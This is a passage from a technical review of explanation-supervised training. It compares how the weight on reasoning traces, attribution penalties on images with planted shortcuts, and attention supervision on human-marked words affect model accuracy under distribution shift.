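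Half of the results in the last column rise and half fall, with an average change of under 0.1 points. This calculation may slightly understate the schedule's benefit, because the questions on which models used to get stuck are probably hard. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from models that stop reasoning and answer. Perek and colleagues encourage this directly by counting the marker that closes the trace as part of the answer.

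*Reason2Decide*, by Hasan and colleagues, also shifts weight toward the label early in joint training. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on all tokens, then continues with a loss on the answer tokens only, so λ drops to zero more abruptly.

Shi and colleagues report an improvement of about 5% in a score that is 70% accuracy and 30% correct formatting. That figure is based mostly on relative changes. In points, the score rose by an average of 3.8 across five models. Some of this gain comes from markers around the trace and the answer, which the baseline lacked. Against a baseline with the same markers, the gain is 3.0 points. The second stage also adds training, and none of the four strategies they compare has a second stage that trains on all the tokens.

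They also tried training on the answer tokens from the start. They report higher accuracy than with training on all tokens for four of the five models, but formatting got worse. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-8B produced the required markers in only 59% of its outputs, down from 99.8%. Its combined score on those problems implies an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 83% when training on all tokens, so accuracy did not improve in every case.

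Training with λ = 0 while keeping the explanation tokens in the input differs from training on labels alone, because the network predicts the answer with the correct trace in its input. If the trace already states the result, the network can learn to copy it without learning which features of the question matter. At test time, the network has to write its own trace, which the loss never trained it to do.

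### A weight for every token

Some words in a trace carry the reasoning and others are filler, so a single λ for the whole trace is crude. Gong and colleagues give each token its own weight, using the same kind of inner product as the formula for the label loss. For the t-th token, they define a utility

s_t = ⟨∇L, ∇ℓ_t⟩

where ∇ℓ_t is the gradient of that token's loss and ∇L is the gradient of the average loss over the training distribution. The token's weight is then proportional to exp(τ·s_t), where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. At τ = 0 all tokens count equally.

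Gong and colleagues take a tiny trial step that lowers the loss on another batch, then measure how much the loss on each token falls. Tokens whose loss falls most have the highest utility. This avoids calculating a separate gradient for each of 3,000 tokens, which would be far too slow. Concentrating the weight on a few tokens makes the updates noisier, so they also shrink the updates so that their variance matches that of ordinary training.

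Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on mathematics and coding traces. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, models trained with the token weights scored 31.0, against 29.0 with equal weights. The smallest and largest Qwen models and Llama accounted for most of the gain. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average changed by about 0.1 points. The tests that Gong and colleagues call out-of-domain are other benchmarks of difficult questions, and they do not break the link between any known shortcut and the answer.

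One of the baselines randomly dropped 80% of the trace tokens from the loss. Its average score was 28.8, almost the same as with all the tokens. This result and the tiny effect of the fixed weights in *Balanced Thinking* suggest that accuracy can be quite insensitive to the total weight on a long trace.

The loss L in the utility covers all tokens, and the answer contributes very little to it. A high utility therefore means that a token helps the network predict traces in general, but the token may not help it predict the answer, let alone learn the intended feature. Tokens that teach a shortcut also have a high utility if the shortcut helps predict much of the training text. Gong and colleagues mention a related risk, that reweighting could overemphasise spurious patterns that leak the final answer. They consider it rare and suggest countermeasures such as randomly masking parts of the input.

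Another baseline, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the network already gives to the correct token. This is meant to stop unlikely tokens from dominating the updates, but it also reduces the weight on exceptions to a shortcut, because those tokens are unlikely too.

In the three-bit parity example, the pushes for and against the shortcut balance at 0.0475 each under the ordinary loss. If such a rule also applies to the label, it multiplies each push by the probability of the correct label, giving about 0.045 for the shortcut and 0.0024 against it. The examples that favour the shortcut then outweigh the exceptions by 19 to 1, so the network's confidence in the shortcut keeps growing.

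This problem does not show up in the benchmark scores. Dynamic fine-tuning scored highest on the out-of-domain benchmarks for the two larger Qwen models. With the largest model, it scored 49.6%, compared with 45.9% for Gong and colleagues' own weights and 43.8% for equal weights.

### Label-only copies as a hidden weight

Developers can also change the balance through the training data. Ross and colleagues gave their explanation models a label-only copy of every example. The copies add label tokens but no explanation tokens, so they work like a lower λ.

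Adding a label-only copy of each example lowers the explanation's weight by an amount that depends on how the loss is averaged. An e-SNLI example has about 2 label tokens and 16.8 explanation tokens, so the label makes up 11% of the target tokens. If the loss is averaged over all tokens in a batch, the copy raises the label's share to 4 of 20.8 tokens, or 19%. If the loss is averaged within each example first, the copy counts as much as the version with the explanation, and the label's share rises to 55%. These shares correspond to λ = 4.2 and λ = 0.8 in the per-part convention.

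If a model writes the label first, the copy changes little besides the weight, because the network predicts the label from the same question in both versions. If the model writes the explanation first, the copy also trains it to answer directly from the question, and those direct answers can rely on a shortcut even if the written reasoning is sound.

Ross and colleagues tested their models on shifted data, unlike the studies above that set or varied λ. But they trained all their explanation models with the copies, so the tests compare only one balance of label and explanation with no explanation. The harm they found in many of the models trained on plentiful data might have been smaller or larger at another weight.

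## Images with planted shortcuts: correcting what the network looks at

Few of the experiments on loss weights tested what happens when a known shortcut fails. Such tests are easier to build with images, because researchers can paste a shortcut into the training pictures and leave it out, or scramble it, in the test. Explanations are simple too: a person, or the program that made the picture, marks the pixels that matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such marks into a training loss. (This is Andrew Ross. A different Ross led the study of text classifiers that write explanations.)

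### Penalising the gradient outside the marked region

The method penalises the network's input gradient on irrelevant pixels, so that small changes there have little effect on the output:

L = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ) + λ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p(k | xₙ))²

A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p(k | xₙ) is the probability of class k. A small term, left out here, limits the size of the weights. The penalty isn't designed to enlarge the gradient on relevant pixels, because nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

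The logarithm keeps the penalty from vanishing when the network is confident. With two classes, let z be the score that determines the probability p of the first class. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z, or about 1% of it at p = 0.99, so a network could rely entirely on a shortcut and still have a tiny gradient. The gradient of the sum of the two log probabilities is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of z, or 98% of it in magnitude at p = 0.99.

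Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. In training, the square's shade indicated the digit, but in the test set the shade was random. A network trained on labels alone got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. Applying the penalty to the squares brought accuracy back to the level for ordinary digits.

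Another experiment used tiny coloured images whose labels all fitted two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule until the team marked the corners as irrelevant, and then it learned the top-row rule. This switch took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included some of them. The change was gradual as λ rose, and over a wide range of values the network used a mixture of both rules.

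Validation accuracy doesn't help in choosing λ when the shortcut also works on the validation data, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two loss terms are about equal at the start of training. In most of their experiments, this gave λ = 1,000. A value off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ the network did no better than guessing. Lampinen and colleagues later set the weight for the odd-one-out agents in much the same way.

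### What happens between the training images

A network can satisfy the penalty at every training image and still depend on the shortcut for other inputs, as with the gradient constraints of Pukdee and colleagues. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows this with points on a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter. After training with the penalty, the boundary between the classes ran vertically past every training point, as intended, but curved between the points. A strong penalty on the size of the weights straightened the boundary, but smoothing a network this much can reduce accuracy.

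Their alternative searches for the change to the irrelevant region of each training image that most increases the loss, then trains the network to give the right label anyway. Heo and colleagues used a harder version of the digit task, in which a coloured block fills half the image and indicates a wrong digit in the test. Accuracy was 15.1% with labels only, 72.5% with the gradient penalty, 67.6% with the worst-case changes and 96.9% with both. The gradient penalty alone had weakened the influence of both the block and the digit, and the worst-case changes alone had left some of the block's influence in place.

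Adding random noise to the block gave only 29.5%. A linear example shows why. Suppose D shortcut pixels each equal the label exactly, and one intended feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. After training with random noise on the shortcut pixels, those pixels account for D/(D + K) of the prediction. With K = 10 and 90 shortcut pixels, their share is still 90%, because the network can average over the pixels and cancel most of the noise.

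### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

These tests measure whether accuracy recovers. Dembinsky and colleagues compared penalties on attribution with other uses of the same marks, which these tests don't do. They pasted greyscale pictures of ten classes of clothing onto small colour photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In the shifted test it matched 10% of the time, which is chance.

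They trained two networks, a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on a large photo collection. The explanation was always the outline of the clothing item. They tried four ways of using it, taken from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a study of networks that answer questions about images.

| Objective | Training target | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the right class from the object alone | cross-entropy(f(x_obj), y) |
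| Uncertainty | equal probabilities when the object is missing | KL(f(x_bg), uniform) |
| Invariance | no attribution outside the object | ‖a ⊙ (1 − M)‖₁ |
| Alignment | an attribution map that matches the object | 1 − cos(a, M) |

Here f is the network and y is the correct class. The image x_obj keeps the object on a plain average background, while x_bg covers the object with a blank circle. M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and a is the non-negative attribution map computed from the input gradient. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, ⊙ multiplies matching pixels, ‖·‖₁ sums absolute values, and cos is 1 when two maps have the same pattern. The team tried weights λ of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for each loss, with five random seeds per value.

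Sufficiency improved the ResNet's accuracy on the shifted test the most, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and alignment, which act on the attribution map, improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average but raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points. Uncertainty rarely helped. The vision transformer showed the same pattern, with smaller gains because it started out more accurate.

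The gains were largest at high correlations, where the shortcut had done the most damage. Without a shortcut, none of the objectives made a notable difference. Ordinary test accuracy often fell as shifted accuracy rose. The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all four were combined, and combining them often lowered ordinary accuracy considerably.

### Cutting the shortcut away

Sufficiency worked best for the coloured square, and for backgrounds at high correlations. In both cases, removing everything outside the object removes the shortcut. A network that relies only on the square then has no information about the class, so with ten equally common classes its loss on x_obj is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. Raising λ therefore favours the intended feature, as in the odd-one-out task with recombined values.

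Training on a written explanation can leave the label output's weights unchanged, as in the toy network with "sleeping". The sufficiency loss changes them directly because it is a label loss. It also avoids the slowdown seen in the parity tasks, because the object-only images contain no shortcut to fit.

The colour cast also tints the clothing, so x_obj still contains the shortcut. Sufficiency gave smaller and less consistent gains with this shortcut. The attribution penalties still gave only small gains, but these were closer to sufficiency's.

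Even when the shortcut is separable, the sufficiency loss doesn't stop a network from using it. The network can satisfy this loss by recognising the clothing when the square is missing and relying on the square when it is present. The uncertainty loss should prevent this, since it penalises confident answers when the object is missing, but a network could learn to recognise the blank circle and give equal probabilities only when the circle is there. In the experiments, the uncertainty loss sometimes lowered accuracy on shortcut-only images, but accuracy on object-only images often fell as well.

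Tests on those single-feature images confirm that the sufficiency objective changed which feature the network relied on, as well as its accuracy. Before any correction, the ResNet did better on the square alone than on the clothing alone, even when the square had matched only half of the training labels. Sufficiency shifted the network towards the clothing more reliably than any other single objective did.

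### Better maps from the same behaviour

The 14-point gain in attribution is less impressive because training optimised almost the same number that Dembinsky and colleagues later reported. If the map a sums to 1, the invariance loss is exactly the share of attribution outside the object, and they measured plausibility mainly by the share inside it. Most of the improvement appeared with attribution methods that use gradients, as the training signal does. It was weaker and less consistent with methods that cover parts of the image and observe the effect.

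The square's share of the attribution can also fall without the network relying on the square any less. Suppose the gradient has a total size of 1 on the square and 1 on the clothing, so each has half of the attribution. If training raises the clothing's gradient to 3, the square's share falls to a quarter, but the output is as sensitive to the square as before. The penalty of Ross and colleagues avoids this particular problem because it measures the gradient's size rather than its share.

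Chest X-rays show the same split between maps and behaviour. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect pneumonia using data in which 90% of the sick patients' images came from one X-ray view, then reversed this in the test data. The scores below are the probability of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap measures how well the pixels with the highest input gradients match the regions experts marked, where 1 is a perfect match.

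| Training method | Score, view reversed in test | Overlap, view reversed in test | Score when view and disease are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Images with the unmarked pixels shuffled | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Matching hidden features of full and shuffled images | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| GradMask (another gradient penalty) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

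Matching the hidden features gave the best score on the reversed test, although the overlap fell slightly. GradMask gave the best overlap, but its score was no better than guessing. The methods that most improved scores on the reversed test also did the most harm when there was no shortcut to correct. Viviano and colleagues tried values of λ only up to 10, so the poor result for the penalty of Ross and colleagues may partly reflect too small a weight, although the scale of the gradients differs between the two studies.

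Faithfulness followed neither accuracy nor plausibility. To measure it, Dembinsky and colleagues replaced pixels in n steps, first from the most to the least important according to the map, then in the opposite order. Let Mᵢ be 1 if the original prediction survives step i in the first order and 0 if not, and let Lᵢ be the same for the second. The score is

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

An attribution map gets a high faithfulness score if replacing its top pixels changes the prediction early. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, the sufficiency objective improved accuracy on shifted data and increased reliance on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods. When a coloured square matched the class 95% of the time, the combined objective improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but the faithfulness score fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues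 think the maps shifted towards the object more than the network's behaviour did.

The score may also favour networks that use small shortcuts. Suppose there are 20 steps and the prediction survives almost to the end in the second order. If it fails at the first step of the first order, perhaps because that step covers the square, the score is about 5.5. A network that recognises a whole coat might tolerate losing a fifth of the pixels, so its prediction would survive four steps of the first order and the score would drop to 2.3, even if the map ranks every pixel correctly.

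### Choosing λ with the shifted test

Dembinsky and colleagues reported each objective's results at the λ that gave the highest accuracy on the shifted test. An appendix mentions tuning on the validation set, but the main results use the shifted test. Choosing λ on the shifted test assumes that the developer already knows the shortcut and has labelled images in which it fails. That developer could also train on those images. In the text experiments of Ludan and colleagues, adding ten such examples to the prompt recovered much of the lost accuracy without any explanations.

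The procedure also inflates small gains. If the accuracy at each of the five values of λ has independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five will be about 1.2 points too high on average, even if λ has no effect. The largest average gain from the attribution penalties was 1.6 points. Selection inflates the gain from sufficiency in the same way, but that gain was 4.8 points, so more of it could be real, and the results on the single-feature images support a real effect.

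Other selection criteria change which method looks best. A developer who selects by plausibility would choose invariance or alignment, which improve the maps more consistently under that criterion. Selecting by ordinary accuracy would rule out some of the most useful corrections, because they reduce accuracy while the shortcut still works. Dembinsky and colleagues found that choosing λ to improve one measure did not reliably improve the others.

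Ross and colleagues' rule can be applied with only the marks, without shifted images, and it suggests that the attribution penalties could have had larger weights. The invariance loss was up to 100 times smaller than the label loss, particularly for the vision transformer, yet the largest λ was 1. Dembinsky and colleagues considered this range sufficient because even small weights changed the maps and the effect then levelled off. That is a reason to stop if the aim is a better map, but it is still unknown whether a larger weight would have changed the answers.

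### Methods that report larger gains

Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that a joint loss can stall training because the label and explanation gradients can point in opposite directions. They also argue that attribution maps are a poor guide to what a network uses. Their method alternates between an ordinary training step on the labels and a second stage that uses the explanations. In the second stage, the network processes a copy of the image that shows only the marked region, and an extra layer learns to turn the features of the full image into those of the marked region. This stage updates only the extra layer, so the explanation gradients do not change the layers that extract the features.

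One task was to tell apart two bird species that differ mainly in beak size, using 60 training photographs with the beaks marked. The others were to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones, and to tell triangles that pointed up from triangles that pointed down. In a second version of each task, a square added to the training images indicated the class, but the test images had no square. Each cell gives test accuracy after training without the squares, then after training with them.

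| Task and number of training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 60 | 68.4% / 69.8% | 74.9% / 73.3% | 86.0% / 87.8% |
| Foxes and cats, 500 | 75.4% / 61.1% | 78.5% / 56.1% | 87.4% / 69.8% |
| Foxes and cats, 1,000 | 83.7% / 60.1% | 81.5% / 60.5% | 90.3% / 72.8% |
| Triangles, 100 | 68.7% / 60.6% | 64.3% / 57.5% | 87.4% / 78.4% |

The two-stage method is the most accurate in every cell, but the bird results are little evidence that it corrects shortcuts. The planted squares did not lower the label-only accuracy there, and the method's 18-point lead is just as large without them. The lead seems to come from showing the network where to look when it has few examples. On the drawings, the squares did lower the label-only accuracy substantially, but the two-stage networks lost 9 to 18 points too. They lost clearly less than the label-only networks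 only with 1,000 foxes and cats.

Training the stages separately mattered in some cases. When Tao and Shokri trained the extra layer jointly with the rest, accuracy on the unmodified birds fell from 86.0% to 77.2%, but accuracy on 100 triangles hardly changed. They set the penalty's λ by the rule of Ross and colleagues, which gave 0.001 for the drawings, a millionth of the earlier value of 1,000. Their method, like sufficiency, shows the network the marked region on its own, so its success is consistent with the results of Dembinsky and colleagues.

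*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* is harder to reconcile with them, because it does train on the attribution map. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) took networks that could already classify photographs and trained them further on just 1,500 images. Other models proposed the relevant parts, such as a bird's beak and wings, and located them in the images. One loss term raised attribution on these parts, another lowered it elsewhere, and a third kept the network's classifications stable. The first two terms had weights of 2 and 4.8 relative to the third.

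One vision transformer's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard networks fail on them, and from 35.1% to 42.3% on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints. Accuracy improved about as much on classes missing from the 1,500 images as on the classes they included. These networks may have needed less correction than the ResNet in the clothing experiment, since they had already learned to recognise the objects and perhaps only had to rely on them more.

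It is less certain that the networks improved by ignoring the background. Without the term that lowers attribution outside the marked regions, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell back to 19.1%, but on ObjectNet it was still 41.7%. We also need to check whether the gains depend on which regions are marked, as scrambled text checked whether the content of written explanations mattered. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work on answering questions about images in which the gains persisted when the marked regions were random. When Elisha and colleagues replaced the marked parts with the outline of the whole object, accuracy fell by about two points on ImageNet-A and less than one on ObjectNet.

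## Words marked as relevant: attention training and its trade-off with accuracy

In Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing experiments, attribution penalties improved the maps much more than the answers. When people mark words instead of pixels, many developers train the network's attention rather than its attribution scores. Attention is part of the computation that produces the answer, so changing it might seem a more direct way to change what the network relies on.

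### Turning marks into a target

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different words. At each position, the model gives every word i a weight aᵢ, where the weights sum to 1, and computes the weighted sum Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ of the words' vectors vᵢ. Many text classifiers build on BERT, a language model that adds a special token to the start of the text, and predict the label from the vector at that token's position. Attention training compares the attention weights at that position with the words people marked as relevant, and adds the mismatch to the label loss.

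Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, use the review "I hate this movie" as an example, with "hate" marked. They write the marks as 0, 1, 0, 0 and convert them into target weights that sum to 1:

target for word i = exp(mᵢ) / Σₖ exp(mₖ)

where mᵢ is the mark on word i. This gives "hate" a target of 0.48 and each of the other words 0.17. In long texts, the same formula gives a weak target. The film reviews in their main dataset average 489 tokens, 33 of them marked. A network that matched the target perfectly would give the marked tokens only about 16% of its attention, compared with 7% if it spread its attention evenly.

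Another method adds an output that predicts which words a person marked, instead of training attention directly. This output shares its hidden layers with the label output, as the explanation head did in the odd-one-out agents. In a stricter design, one network selects words and a second network answers using only those words.

### Random words help almost as much

Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT and the newer DeBERTa on sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and stance detection (whether a text is for or against something). They supervised the attention weights in the last layer, averaged over its parallel attention units, or heads. They tried five ways of measuring the mismatch, and none worked best in every case.

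Their loss is

L = L_label + λ·b·L_attention

where b is the ratio of the label loss to the attention loss in an untrained model, so the two terms start out equal at λ = 1. For BERT on film reviews, b was 0.42 for one measure of mismatch and about 54 million for another, which squares the differences between very small weights. Some earlier studies simply added the attention loss with a weight of 1, and at this scale a squared-error loss would have had almost no effect.

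The team searched for the best λ between 0.1 and 100, using the score on ordinary development data. With the squared-error loss on film reviews, the best λ for BERT fell from 61 with 100 training reviews to 0.1 with all 1,472. The other losses showed no such trend. The team tried only 20 combinations of λ and learning rate.

As a control, they also trained the networks to attend to randomly chosen words. They chose as many words as people had marked and avoided the marked words where possible. The table shows BERT's F1 scores, averaged over the five attention losses. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

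| Training reviews | Film reviews: no attention loss / people's marks / random words | Yelp business reviews: no attention loss / people's marks / random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 / 0.62 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.48 / 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.44 / 0.58 / 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.74 / 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.53 / 0.76 / 0.74 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 / 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.80 / 0.79 |

With 500 reviews, attention training improved the score by 0.15 on film reviews and by 0.23 on Yelp reviews, which were not in the training data. Training attention on random words produced almost the same gains, so most of the benefit cannot come from the information in the marks. Herrewijnen and colleagues think the extra loss acts as noise that prevents overfitting. To check this, they shuffled the training labels so that there was no real pattern to learn. Without attention training, BERT began to memorise the shuffled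 labels after about 100 steps, but attention training prevented this whichever words it targeted.

Training on marked words changes attention. With all the training data from SST, a set of short film-review snippets, one of the losses raised the chance that a marked word gets more attention than an unmarked one from 49% to 83%. SHAP, an attribution method, estimates each word's contribution by removing different combinations of words. When words were ranked by SHAP instead of attention, the same measure fell slightly, from 64% to 61%. Either the networks' reliance on the marked words changed little or SHAP did not detect the change.

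The last layer's attention can change without changing the answer, because each vector vᵢ already contains information from other words. Moving 0.3 of the attention from an exclamation mark to "hate" changes the weighted sum by 0.3(v_hate − v_!). If earlier layers have copied the punctuation signal to both positions, the signal cancels out in this difference, so it still reaches the answer in full.

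### A shortcut in the punctuation

The relevance marks did matter in a further experiment. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, ending sentences in positive reviews with exclamation marks and those in negative reviews with question marks. One test set reversed this pattern and another kept the original punctuation. The table gives results for one attention loss per model, squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa.

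| Model and share of training reviews changed | Reversed punctuation: no attention loss / people's marks / random words | Original punctuation: no attention loss / people's marks / random words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25% | 0.07 / 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.89 / 0.90 / 0.86 |
| BERT, 50% | 0.00 / 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.86 / 0.80 |
| BERT, 75% | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.83 / 0.57 |
| DeBERTa, 25% | 0.51 / 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.89 / 0.89 / 0.94 |
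| DeBERTa, 50% | 0.16 / 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.90 / 0.95 / 0.94 |
| DeBERTa, 75% | 0.05 / 0.37 / 0.20 | 0.88 / 0.94 / 0.93 |

The random words never included exclamation or question marks, so training attention towards either the random words or the words people marked drew it away from the shortcut. For BERT, only the words people marked helped, so it matters where the attention goes instead. DeBERTa's gains are less certain, because scores on the reversed test often varied by 0.2 or more between the three runs. Some other attention losses worked less well. With one that only requires marked words to rank above unmarked ones, random words did as well as the words people marked when 75% of the reviews were changed.

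At 75%, BERT learned the intended feature better but did not drop the shortcut. People's marks raised its score from 0.55 to 0.83 on reviews with the original punctuation, so it had learned much more about sentiment words. On reviews with reversed punctuation, it still got almost everything wrong because it followed the misleading punctuation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also varied λ for models trained with half of the reviews changed. When the targets were people's marks, raising λ improved the score on reversed punctuation. Few other sweeps over an explanation weight include a shifted test. In an earlier search on unchanged reviews, they had chosen λ = 0.34 for the same loss, model and number of examples, so tuning on ordinary data can easily give a λ that is too small to counter a shortcut.

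### Marks that transfer and marks that don't

Ordinary tests can also fail to show a benefit of marks. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, trained BERT and a similar model, ELECTRA, on film reviews with marked words and on inference pairs from e-SNLI. They compared training on labels alone with a shared network that predicts both the label and the marks, and with a pipeline that selects words and then predicts the label from only those words. The table shows ELECTRA's accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference, as percentages averaged over five runs.

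| Test set | Labels only | Also predicts the marks | Answers from selected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: film reviews like those in training | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Sentiment: film reviews edited to reverse the label | 91.6 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| Sentiment: Amazon product reviews | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Sentiment: Yelp reviews | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Inference: pairs like those in training | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
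| Inference: edited premises | 80.8 | 78.0 | 72.2 |
| Inference: pairs from other kinds of text | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

Training on the marks raises accuracy on Yelp reviews by up to 16 points, though it appears not to help on the ordinary sentiment test. Katakkar and colleagues did not include random marks, so part of this gain could come from the noise effect that Herrewijnen and colleagues found. The edited film reviews are a more direct test for shortcuts, because people changed only what was needed to reverse the sentiment. On those reviews, the shared network gains two points and the pipeline gains none.

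For inference, the marks did not help ELECTRA on any test, probably because sentiment words keep their meaning across reviews, while no single word implies entailment. Annotators marked 21% of the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews and 80% in the inference data, where a word can support entailment in one pair and contradiction in another.

The inference marks may even strengthen a shortcut. Katakkar and colleagues measured word overlap as the number of words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It averaged 0.25 for entailment and 0.16 for contradiction. When they counted only marked words, the averages were 0.30 and 0.09, which more than doubles the difference. Concentrating on the marked words therefore makes the overlap cue, which HANS was built to expose, clearer to a network. This may depend on the method, because Katakkar and colleagues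 cite an earlier study in which attention training did improve inference on both ordinary and shifted tests.

Marking more reviews did not always improve accuracy. ELECTRA's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 79.0% when the shared network had marks for only a quarter of the film reviews, and 75.5% when it had marks for all of them. Katakkar and colleagues suspect that the number of marked examples changes the balance between the two losses. If so, changing that number has an effect similar to changing λ.

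### Sufficiency does not predict the benefit

It would save a lot of annotation if developers could tell in advance which marks are worth training on. A natural candidate is sufficiency, which compares a trained model's confidence in the correct label when it sees the whole text and when it sees only the marked words:

sufficiency score = p(label | whole text) − p(label | marked words)

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 from the whole text and 0.75 from the marked words alone, the score is 0.05, and the marked words are nearly sufficient. A negative score means the other words made the model less confident in the correct label.

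In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether low scores predict a benefit from attention training. They trained four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets and added an attention loss without a separate weight. The average score rose in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. About ten of these gains were consistent across runs, judging by their confidence intervals, and half of those were for BERT.

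Attention training helped BERT most in detecting arguments on topics missing from the training data, where its F1 score rose from 0.69 to 0.79, compared with about 0.82 on familiar topics. But the other three models did slightly worse on the new topics with attention training than without it.

Sufficiency did not predict which tasks would benefit. For BERT, lower sufficiency scores correlated with larger gains (r = −0.49), but a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance with only six datasets. The other models showed little or no relationship.

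Kamp and colleagues expected more correct predictions on individual texts where the marked words were sufficient, but they found the opposite or no relationship. In an argument task with two labels, BERT was always right when the score exceeded 0.5 and always wrong when it was below −0.5. This follows arithmetically for the model used to compute the scores, because the score can exceed 0.5 only if the whole text gives the correct label a probability above 0.5, which with two labels means that the model is right. A score below −0.5 requires a probability below 0.5, so the model is wrong.

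Kamp and colleagues therefore prefer to call the score "contextual impact", because it depends on the unmarked words as much as on the marked ones. If a model relies on punctuation, its confidence drops when only the marked words remain, so the score is high even if those words contain everything a person needs to choose the label. Because the score depends on both the text and the model, it can't be used to measure how good the marks are.

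### Missing words cost more than extra ones

Annotators often disagree about which words to mark. Kamp and colleagues compared two types of target on the hate speech data. One included every word that any annotator had marked, and the other included only the words that all of them had marked. The broader targets helped more for three of the four models, and both types helped the fourth equally.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022), in *What to Learn, and How*, explain why broad marks might be better. They tested a BERT model trained on whole texts on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset. When the model saw the question, a proposed answer and only the marked part of the passage, its accuracy was 74%, compared with 68% on whole texts. This advantage disappeared once they had removed about 40% of the marked words. Adding the same number of irrelevant words lowered accuracy far less.

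The usual loss for predicting marks gives the same weight to missing a marked word as to selecting an unmarked one. Carton and colleagues trained one network to select words and another to answer from them, and weighted missed words up to five times as heavily as wrongly selected ones. They also tried selecting whole sentences, and labelling words as important or unimportant without hiding any. Another variant ignored marks that led the model to a wrong answer.

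| Model on MultiRC | Accuracy | Marked words it selected | Selected words that people had marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 68.1% | – | – |
| Usual loss for predicting marks | 67.0% | 52.9% | 41.5% |
| Best combination | 71.2% | 78.4% | 44.9% |

Carton and colleagues conclude that matching human marks as accurately as possible is not necessarily the best aim. The experiment with damaged marks supports this, but the table supports it only partly, because the best model also agreed with people more. The evidence is clearer on e-SNLI, where the best model selected more of the marked words than the model with the usual loss (86.2% against 76.0%) but also more irrelevant words. Its accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 87.8% for the model with the usual loss, but this was only slightly better than ordinary BERT's 89.7%.

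The best model on MultiRC was one of 72 the team trained, so its three-point lead over BERT may be partly luck. In a regression over all the runs, which is less open to this problem, the extra weight on marked words raised accuracy by 1.7 points on MultiRC and 0.7 on a fact-checking dataset. Ignoring unhelpful marks had no benefit on any dataset. The team also tried values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for λ, the weight on the whole selection loss, but the regression doesn't include λ.

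The best models on all three datasets tagged the important words instead of hiding the others. This weakens the link between explanation and answer, because the network can again use a shortcut in an unimportant word. Hiding the other words ensures that the answer comes from the selected ones, but the selection itself can reveal the label. When Carton and colleagues trained BERT on the marked words alone, it got nearly every e-SNLI label right. They attribute this to the annotators' instructions, which differed by label and so could affect which words were marked.

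### The accuracy–plausibility curve

If better agreement with people costs accuracy, a single λ shows only one possible compromise. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, trained models across the whole range with the loss

L = w₁ L_label + w₂ L_marks, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

This corresponds to λ = w₂/w₁, apart from a small penalty on the size of the weights. L_marks does not involve attention. The network scores the marked words on their own and two random selections of words from the same text, and the loss rewards it for scoring the marked words higher:

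L_marks = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln( exp(g(marksᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(g(selectionᵢⱼ)) )

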